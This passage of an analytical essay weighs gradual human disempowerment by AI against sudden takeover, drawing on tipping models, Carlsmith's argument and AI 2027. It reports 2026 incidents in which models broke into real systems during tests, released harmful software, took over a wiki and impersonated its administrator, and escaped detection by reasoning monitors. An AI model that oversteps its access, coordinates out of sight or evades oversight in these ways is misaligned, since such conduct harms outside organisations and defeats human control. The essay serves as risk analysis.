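| Outside support, *a* | Healthy state, *x* | Sudden drop in *x* that the office can just survive |
|---|---|---|
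| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

From the first row to the last, the office's performance falls by 37%, but the shock it can survive shrinks by 89%. A manager who watched only performance would badly underestimate the danger. Once *a* falls just below −0.385, the healthy state vanishes and *x* drops to about −1.15 without any shock. Restoring *a* to 0 does not restore the healthy state, because *x* then settles at −1. To recover it, the city would have to raise *a* above 0.385, well beyond what the office needed when it was working. The equation is an illustration that has not been fitted to any society, and its numbers do not stand for any real budget or caseload.

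The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes a similar problem with banks in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could still borrow from another, so early failures did not lead to stricter rules. Central banks now use stress tests to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh suggests similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI. The benefits office could run one by switching off its software for a day and counting the claims its staff manage to pay.

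Links between institutions could turn one failure into many. *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues, 2019) models networks of up to hundreds of tipping elements, in which each element that tips pushes its neighbours towards their own thresholds. When the links were weak, the tipping did not spread. At intermediate strengths, a cascade in a random network usually either stopped early or reached nearly every element. Tightly clustered networks were more vulnerable, because an element could receive one push directly and another through a neighbour. This supports Kasirzadeh's claim that connections matter, but she does not estimate how strong the links between real institutions are.

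### The search for a real threshold

Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the threshold either. She leaves that to later research, along with testing models against historical data and identifying warning signs that a collapse is near. By June 2026 researchers were still looking for tipping points in gradual disempowerment, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists finding them as a research priority.

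*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) tries to estimate a related threshold. In its model, people hand over more work as AI becomes better than they are, and their skills fade without practice. AI capability is measured as a share of expert human performance. In the simulations, average human skill stays above 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, while AI capability is below 0.80. Skill falls to 0.59 when AI capability reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 at 0.90. Park, Kim and Han put the threshold near 0.85, and on their reading of four benchmarks, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023.

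The sharp drop at 0.85 comes from the structure of Park and colleagues' model, and they call it a "model-derived hypothesis". They used studies of students, doctors, pilots and people who navigate by GPS to estimate how fast skills fade, but those studies do not show a sharp drop at 0.85 or any other value. The predicted drop is also in people's skills, which are only one part of a society's resilience.

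*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) shows what could produce such a split. In its model, people who delegate a fixed share of their work end up at a single level of skill. But if they delegate more whenever AI outperforms them, small differences at the start can lead to opposite outcomes. Under the model's default settings, a person who starts out exactly as skilled as the AI and delegates 30% of tasks at first eventually becomes fully skilled and stops delegating. If they start at 35%, they eventually delegate everything and lose the skill. Huang and Vishnoi present this as a qualitative picture and did not calibrate it to real people.

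Another result from Park and colleagues counts against the idea that small disruptions always weaken society. With AI capability at 0.90, long-run human skill is 0.13 if the AI never fails, but 0.35 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time, because people then have to practise. The accumulative hypothesis therefore needs to distinguish harms that also build skills from harms that only do damage. For example, an outage at the benefits office gives caseworkers practice at deciding claims, but a leak of claimants' medical records gives them no such practice.

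### Would the collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency. That is a good reason to think a collapse could spread everywhere, but a much weaker reason to think it would be permanent, since economies recovered from the pandemic. The best version of her reply may be that a global collapse would leave no unharmed neighbours to help rebuild. This would make recovery slower and harder, but would not rule it out.

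*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost their influence and have no realistic way to ever regain it, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. The MISTER scenario does not meet this standard. It ends in war and widespread dysfunction, with recovery "extremely challenging", but Kasirzadeh does not explain what would keep the survivors from rebuilding over the following century.

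The models do not establish that a collapse would be unrecoverable, so that part of the accumulative hypothesis is still an assumption. In the tipping equation, enough outside support always brings the healthy state back. Park and colleagues describe near-total dependence on AI as practically irreversible, but the recovery time in their model depends on how well they assume people can relearn a skill that has almost disappeared. When they raise that capacity from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery time falls from about 78 units to 28. They recommend protecting this capacity with training programmes, written records and apprenticeships. Even if recovery were possible, a long and terrible collapse would justify much of the same preparation.

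### A slow path with a sudden end

It is also unclear whether a path that ends with a blackout counts as gradual. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) says the accumulative and decisive hypotheses differ in speed, but it describes threats building up until a trigger point, when people lose control. On that description, people still have control until the blackout and then lose it suddenly.

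The size of the trigger helps decide whether a collapse belongs on the gradual or the sudden path. In the tipping equation, an office at −0.38 collapses after a drop of just over 0.11, which it would have survived easily at any earlier row in the table. If shocks of that size happen every few months, it hardly matters which one causes the collapse, and the slow decline is mostly to blame. If the shock is so large that even a healthy society would have collapsed, the decline explains little, and the case belongs on the sudden path. The grid attack in the MISTER scenario may well be that large.

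Kasirzadeh proposes guarding against both possibilities, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of agencies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. That seems sensible while nobody knows how large a shock today's institutions could survive.

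## The argument that a sudden event is the main danger

People who expect a sudden loss of control mostly fear that an AI system will seize power and keep it. Engineers can repair a power grid after a blackout because nothing in the grid works against them, but an AI system that had seized power would have a reason to stop people from taking it back and the ability to do so. This is the usual explanation of why humanity could not recover from such a loss as it has from wars and epidemics.

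### Goals that make power useful

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that ability and goals are independent, so a highly capable system could pursue something people find worthless. But some steps help with almost any goal. A system that runs a shipping company and one that searches for new antibiotics can both do more with extra money and computers, and neither can finish its work once someone switches it off. A capable enough planner would therefore find that gaining power was part of the best plan, even if nobody had programmed it to want power. Such a system would also have reason to behave well while it was weak, so good conduct in early tests would be poor evidence of how it would act later.

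Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training could give an AI bad goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food but produced people who invented sweeteners with almost no energy. They also think humanity would get only one attempt, because developers can test their methods on systems too weak to take over but must then rely on those methods for the first system that can.

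The comparison with evolution has a weakness, since developers can look at a model's behaviour and retrain it. But that helps only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it will elsewhere.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that each step would happen by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

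| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, acts and understands its situation at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building a safe version is much harder than building an unsafe one that still looks attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all people permanently lose power | 40% |
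| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probabilities of the six steps multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone who thought the first two steps were now certain would get about 10% without changing the other four. But none of the steps specifies how quickly control would be lost. Carlsmith includes power that many systems gain together, which could happen over decades, so anyone who uses his argument to predict a sudden loss of control needs another premise.

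### When AI does the AI research

That premise is usually that AI will take over AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, describes this month by month. In it, a fictional company automates its programming and then its research. By September 2027 the company is running about 300,000 copies of one system at roughly fifty times the speed of human thought, and its staff can barely follow the work.

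Whether progress would accelerate like this depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than running out of easy discoveries slows it down. If AI's research ability takes a year to double for the first time, the total time for five doublings, a 32-fold increase, depends on how long each of the next four takes.

| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for five doublings |
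|---|---|
| Half as long | 23 months |
| Four fifths as long | 40 months |
| The same | 60 months |
| 1.2 times as long | 89 months |

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the last three together take just over five months, and an inspector who visited twice a year could miss all of them. These figures are only an illustration. Real research also needs chips and experiments, which faster thinking does not provide.

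Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information mattered. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents recreating complex programs, which would take people weeks, so the length of a project may not be the obstacle by itself. Those agents had a finished program to copy, so they did not have to decide what was worth building, as a researcher does.

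By November the assessment was less reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up work inside the company. It says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

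### Which loss would come first

If progress does accelerate, the gradual loss of control may not have time to finish. If the benefits office moves up one stage every three years, it needs six years to go from stage 3 to stage 5. In the fastest row of the table, AI becomes 32 times better at research in under two years, while caseworkers are still signing every decision. In the slowest row, the same improvement takes more than seven years, so the office reaches stage 5 first.

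People who fear a sudden loss of control also think a slow one would be easier to notice and reverse. A slow loss produces many small failures, and the people they harm can complain, sue or vote. Carlsmith expects people to correct systems that cause trouble on a small scale, and worries about failures that become too large for those corrections to contain. A city that regrets stage 4 can hire and train caseworkers again, and the software will not try to stop it. A system that was seeking power, however, might hide that until people could no longer correct it.

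This contrast is fair for the early stages of erosion but less so for the later ones. People can't reverse a loss they haven't noticed, and the office's waiting times and complaint figures improve as it loses control, which makes the loss harder to notice.

A better argument starts from whether AI is faithful to its users. If it is, people will have excellent advisers to warn them that they are gradually losing control, as Davidson argues. Otherwise, power-seeking systems may take over before institutions have finished adapting. In both cases, the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe is less likely. However, the argument leaves out Davidson's middle case, AI that flatters its users without seeking power, and it assumes that rivals who hear the warning can agree to stop.

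### The jump in hacking ability

A takeover would be harder to prevent if dangerous abilities arrived in jumps, and there was a clear jump in 2026. In April, Anthropic considered the hacking skills of its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release, so it gave the model only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compares the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

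Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw in software. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on searching for them had also risen sharply. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked.

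The same analysis gives more evidence for the sudden path. Outside testers found an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved during its development, about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that went to partners in April was much better, so anyone who had tested only the early copy would have badly underestimated it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this kind of problem among its limitations, including the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale.

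But even with a seven-month lead, the model advanced in a direction that was already familiar. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend once one allows for its size and the time that had passed, though he thinks the renewed ability to build larger models effectively did. A similar jump did not follow immediately. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5, released in June, as only modestly better on cybersecurity benchmarks.

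Jumps of this size matter if defenders need longer than a few months to adapt. A hospital that updates its software once a year is vulnerable to attack with or without such a jump. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, people would have to fix software flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

### The incidents of 2026

A takeover requires a system that is both able to act against people and willing to do so. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that on July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January. In all four, the model was told that it had no internet access, but the test had been misconfigured and the connection was open.

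Anthropic first treated these incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. It revised that account after a longer investigation. The case that worried it most involved Mythos 5, which released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. When researchers reran the model from points in the incident and made that evidence clearer, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

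Two other models behaved differently. An internal research model stopped its attack after acknowledging in its reasoning that the target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic calls the faults it found "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models simply believed the false information they were given in the test. That explanation fits the configuration mistake, but not the reruns of Mythos 5 or what Opus 4.7 did.

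In 9 of 43 runs at AISI, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A configuration mistake cannot explain this either, because AISI's testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

OpenAI had its own incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to work on tasks together, and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did.

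None of these incidents was an attempted takeover. In each of Anthropic's four cases, a single copy of a model pursued the exercise it had been given, and Anthropic found no wider goal, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between agents. The wiki incident, however, shows that agents elsewhere have coordinated without permission. Mythos 5 also fits Bostrom's argument in one respect, because it tried to get money for the next step of its task although nobody had told it to. It sought only what that step required, which is much narrower than seeking power in general.

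Bostrom's argument does not require software to rebel, although the word "rogue" does suggest a rebellion, and Moody objects that it is an unhelpful way to describe software. Bostrom feared a system that pursued its goal with great ability and no regard for anything else, and recklessness is a mild form of that disregard.

The incidents are stronger evidence about the limits of testing. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict misbehaviour this severe. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The lower rate is an improvement, but the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

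### OpenAI's pause

In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two main reasons, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic replied that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause.

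OpenAI also changed how it responds to alarms. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they must pause the run. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so pausing within an hour of detection could have cut them short.

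That assumes the alarm goes off. Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the incidents, and they reliably caught this sort of behaviour. But another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them, too, to conclude that nothing was real. An hour might also be too long for a system like the one in *AI 2027*, which could do about two days of thinking in that time.

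The pause is some evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But it was short and covered only part of the work. It also followed a visible incident, and a system that hid its intentions would give no such warning.

### Low risk because of limited ability

On October 20, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. They also questioned Anthropic's assessment methods. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to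 redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. For that to happen, Axios adds, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Developers and testers now have to watch for these abilities. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, each advance makes them less safe unless safeguards improve in time.

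Anthropic's own rating of the sabotage risk from its models has risen, as one would expect. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from its summer 2025 models "very low". The security blog ai.rud.is noted that the rating was "low" by August 2026.

Many researchers are more worried about future systems. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects "we will permanently lose control of it". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such figures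 is making a wild guess. Hubinger's and Hinton's figures also do not separate out the risk from a sudden event, so they are little help in comparing it with the risk from gradual loss of control.

### Access handed over in advance

A takeover would be easier for a system that already had passwords, permissions and people's trust, and routine delegation provides all of these. The darker ending of *AI 2027* depends on such delegation. An AI company's system becomes a trusted adviser to the American government, which lets it help run the economy and build robot factories. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills them. The killing is sudden, but by then the system has already gained most of the power, slowly and with official approval.

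In the benefits office, a hostile or badly faulty model could do little at stage 1 beyond drafting misleading letters, which a caseworker would correct. At stage 5, the same model could stop every rent payment in the city without being any more capable, and the people who knew how to make payments by hand would have retired. If one supplier served 300 cities, a single bad update could reach them all on the same day.

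AI companies are the most important case because models there help build their successors. A flaw that one model introduces into training could carry over to the next model. Bowman and colleagues define the risk as autonomous actions by AI that "substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes", so the catastrophe could come years after the harmful act. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the danger of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without its knowledge or permission.

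These companies already delegate a good deal. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, regards that as ordinary business. It probably is, which is why it belongs on a mixed path, where an AI system can gain access without anyone doing anything unusual. Access can also go unnoticed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a case from Anthropic's August report in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

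A takeover could happen without slow delegation first. In the four Anthropic incidents, the models reached the internet because of a mistake, and then entered systems that nobody had opened to them. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to get whatever access it needed without anyone's help. The slow stage therefore matters most if a system is barely able to take over, because it would need all the access that people had already handed out. A system far beyond human ability would need very little.

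If AI ability grows by a few months' progress at a time, as it did in 2026, people will probably face a system barely capable of a takeover before they face a stronger one. Gradual loss of control and sudden takeover are then better understood as stages, and an office that limits what its software can do without a person also makes a takeover harder. If AI research accelerates as it does in *AI 2027*, the barely capable stage might last only weeks. The two dangers would then be closer to competing priorities, because a takeover would come first and preserving caseworkers' skills would do little to prevent it.

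David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, writes that humanity could lose its power quickly to a rogue AI or more gradually, and that extinction could be more likely than not (Krueger 2026). He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. If it held, the ban would do much more to prevent a sudden loss of control than a gradual one, because existing models can already recommend decisions to a benefits office, and the office could keep adopting those recommendations.

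## The argument that societies notice, resist and adapt

Some researchers expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to correct what goes wrong, or expect people to fight it while they still can. They think it is a serious mistake to leave the public out of stories about losing control to AI, as these stories tend to do. Voters, unions and courts appear in them late, if at all, when they can no longer do much.

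### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for a slow spread of AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can stay in charge of it. They count those two as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is minor. The Ezra Klein Show introduced the essay as "extremely influential" in its October 2026 episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

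Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention. Turning it into a product that can process benefit claims is innovation, and diffusion happens as city offices start using the product. A better model may be released overnight, but each office still has to buy the product, connect it to its records, retrain staff and get legal approval. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds a slower stage in which organisations restructure around the technology. He expects that to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software companies.

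They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier reviewed about 50 kinds of software that predict how individuals will behave or fare, for purposes such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. More complicated models are harder to check before they are used. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly copy a diagnosis a doctor had already made.

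This is good evidence that institutions are slow to adopt new kinds of AI for important decisions, but weaker evidence that they are slow to delegate, because many handed such decisions to simpler software long ago. An official who always defers to an old formula has no more effective control than one who always defers to a language model.

### Supervising the work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working time telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. Narayanan compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who decides where the load goes but doesn't lift it. He estimates that writing and fixing code was only about a third of a software developer's job. The rest is working out what customers need, then testing the software, installing it and taking responsibility for the result.

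If he is right, very fast coding has a limited effect. Suppose a project takes 30 hours, 10 of them coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 21 hours, so the same engineer can finish about 43% more projects. Even if coding took no time, the gain would be only 50%. This assumes that AI does not speed up the other 20 hours, and that assumption is the part of the argument most likely to change.

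Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every AI decision usually fails, because the person becomes a "rubber stamp" or a less careful competitor wins. This happened to the caseworker at stage 3, so they agree with Kulveit and colleagues on this point. They would rather supervise AI through audits, automatic shut-offs, limits on what a system can access, and rules that send only certain cases to a person.

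The benefits office could try this. In the third year of the earlier example, 3,360 claims arrive each day and the staff can properly check 420. If the office lets the software approve claims but not refuse them, and the software recommends refusing one in ten, the staff can check all 336 proposed refusals and still have time to check 84 approvals. They regain effective control over the decisions most likely to make a family lose its home, without the city hiring anyone. But if claims double again the following year, there will be 672 proposed refusals, more than the staff can check. Most of these checks would also miss a fault that made the software pay too little on approved claims.

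Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage such controls, because poorly supervised AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media was an exception, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Gradual loss of control looks more like social media than like a car crash, which has a time, a place and usually a culprit. When the staff of an office slowly forget how to decide claims, nobody can name the day it happened.

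Narayanan shares some of the concern about gradual loss of control. He told his audience that treating AI agents as black boxes "will lead us to gradually give up control over time", and warned that people who use AI for tasks they have not mastered will lose what skill they have. He also said that a world in which AI owned and ran companies would be catastrophic for democracy and human dignity, even if the AI did what its makers intended. Kulveit and colleagues hold a similar view. The main disagreement is whether people can prevent such a world. Narayanan thinks they can, with hard political work.

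### How the predictions have held up

The predictions about jobs have matched the evidence so far. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted their account of the labour market. American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In September Narayanan wrote that many software companies had AI writing nearly all their code and still needed engineers. However, wages also rise before they collapse in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, so these figures do not favour either side.

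It is harder to judge how much work people have handed over. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A count of users, such as the one OpenAI publishes, is therefore a poor measure of how much work AI does or how important that work is.

Reliability remained an obstacle in July 2026, when Narayanan gave his talk. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might handle the same 70% of claims correctly on every attempt, and an office could safely give it those claims. Another agent with the same success rate might fail unpredictably on any claim, three times in ten, and the office could hardly use it unsupervised. Most tests give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability separately in models that three leading companies had released over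 about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

The theory fits AI companies least well. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that people would trust a system with important jobs only after it had done well in minor ones, and that a system without common sense would fail at the minor ones. Yet Anthropic's checks before release did not predict how recklessly Mythos 5 would behave, and the company found agents with unmonitored access to sensitive resources. AI companies build the technology and adopt it fastest, so delays in adoption protect them much less than they protect a hospital.

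Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because much of what happens is unpredictable and people are already near the limit of what can be forecast. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. A tie is consistent with the prediction and is what one would expect if both groups were near the limit, but a clear AI lead in 2027 would refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder to test because a realistic experiment would have to harm its subjects.

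Narayanan's doubts about AI creativity already look too strong. In July he said AI seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, except possibly in narrow areas of mathematics. That same month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a result found with Anthropic's Fable model that he thought brute force was highly unlikely to find. The result was also extremely quick to verify. This fits Narayanan's broader claim that AI does best where people can easily check the answer, which they can't do for most decisions in a benefits office.

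Slow adoption would in any case give little protection against some dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use a new model without waiting for any organisation to adapt. They propose strengthening defences throughout society, but complain that the American government has been too rigid to invest in them. This complaint counts against their own expectation that institutions will adapt.

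*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan, the leading proponent of the view that AI is a normal technology, now partly meets this objection. He says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. In his September note, he says the need for human involvement is good because it gives people places to intervene, and that fully automated AI research could remove them. He would regulate such research directly.

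### The brakes that gradual scenarios leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor reject *technological determinism*, the belief that technology determines how society changes or, in a weaker form, that it is the main cause of social change. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, accuses Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, of holding this belief. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door but people choose whether to walk through it.

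The charge is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, because the process they describe is driven by competition between companies and between states, which is a social force. Jedlička's more specific complaint, that all the feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse, is harder to answer. Real societies also have *negative feedback*, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does. If the benefits office wrongly refused a thousand families, newspapers might report it, the council might lose an election, and its successor might hire more caseworkers. Jedlička says Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only in passing and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

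People act on what they believe, even when it is false. Customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. People may likewise resist AI because of things it did not do. Jedlička notes that whom the public blames for layoffs matters more politically than what caused them. Narayanan says that in every case he and Kapoor examined, the company that blamed layoffs on AI was under financial pressure. If so, some executives are creating opposition to AI by blaming it to avoid embarrassment about their companies' finances.

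Beliefs matter more once people organise around them. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies, their employees and others who depend on them, opposed by people who have lost jobs or independence. He thinks these opponents may be better organised than those who resisted earlier waves of automation, because many would be skilled professionals. The loyalists would organise too, so protest might lead to a long conflict rather than a correction.

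Something similar could happen in private life. Jedlička cites a study by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow attached to AI may defend it politically. Others may show *reactance*, the urge to recover a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. A household assistant could produce either response, depending on whether its owner felt cared for or managed.

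Countries will also respond differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, which relies more on voluntary standards, and China has its own binding rules. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be uniform or global. Critch would reply that businesses move to wherever the rules are loosest. But a benefits office cannot move abroad, and a country that kept its caseworkers could show others what they had lost and help them train new ones.

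Another of Jedlička's institutional mechanisms is lock-in. Early choices, such as whether companies publish their models or what rules they train into them, can affect later systems for a long time. Lock-in could help people keep control if the early choice were, for example, a law giving every claimant the right to a human decision, but it could just as easily preserve a bad arrangement.

Several of these mechanisms would not slow the loss of control, because lock-in and attachment may make AI harder to remove, and loyalists would try to keep it in place. Jedlička does not estimate how strong any of the mechanisms are, and he says his framework is not a complete predictive model. He gives good reasons to expect a bumpier future than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but he leaves open which side would win, and therefore whether people would end up with more control.

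### A break caused by expectation

Jedlička's most original idea is the *social singularity*. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms the world. A social singularity would happen when people's expectation of that point became strong enough to redirect how companies build AI or how governments control it. Protest would count only if it had that effect. Fear of superintelligence might then lead people to prevent it, making the prophecy self-defeating. Jedlička also considers that governments might instead suppress the opposition and protect the existing order for decades.

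The idea is useful because it places society's reaction before the event. It is also hard to test, because Jedlička does not say how strong the reaction would have to be, and he allows that society might follow the gradual path quietly for years before unrest broke out. A decade without unrest would therefore not be evidence against his argument.

Autumn 2026 came closer to such a break than earlier years but did not clearly reach it. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger made the story much bigger by publicly supporting Coxon and giving his own estimate of the risk of extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, which had not become law by early December. OpenAI's brief pause in August was partly a response to what a coming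 model might be able to do, so expectations about future models had some effect on development.

Such alarm may not last. Sinha (2026) thinks, in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, that safety fears have dominated public debate at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. Sinha also thinks talk of rogue superintelligent minds misdirects public concern.

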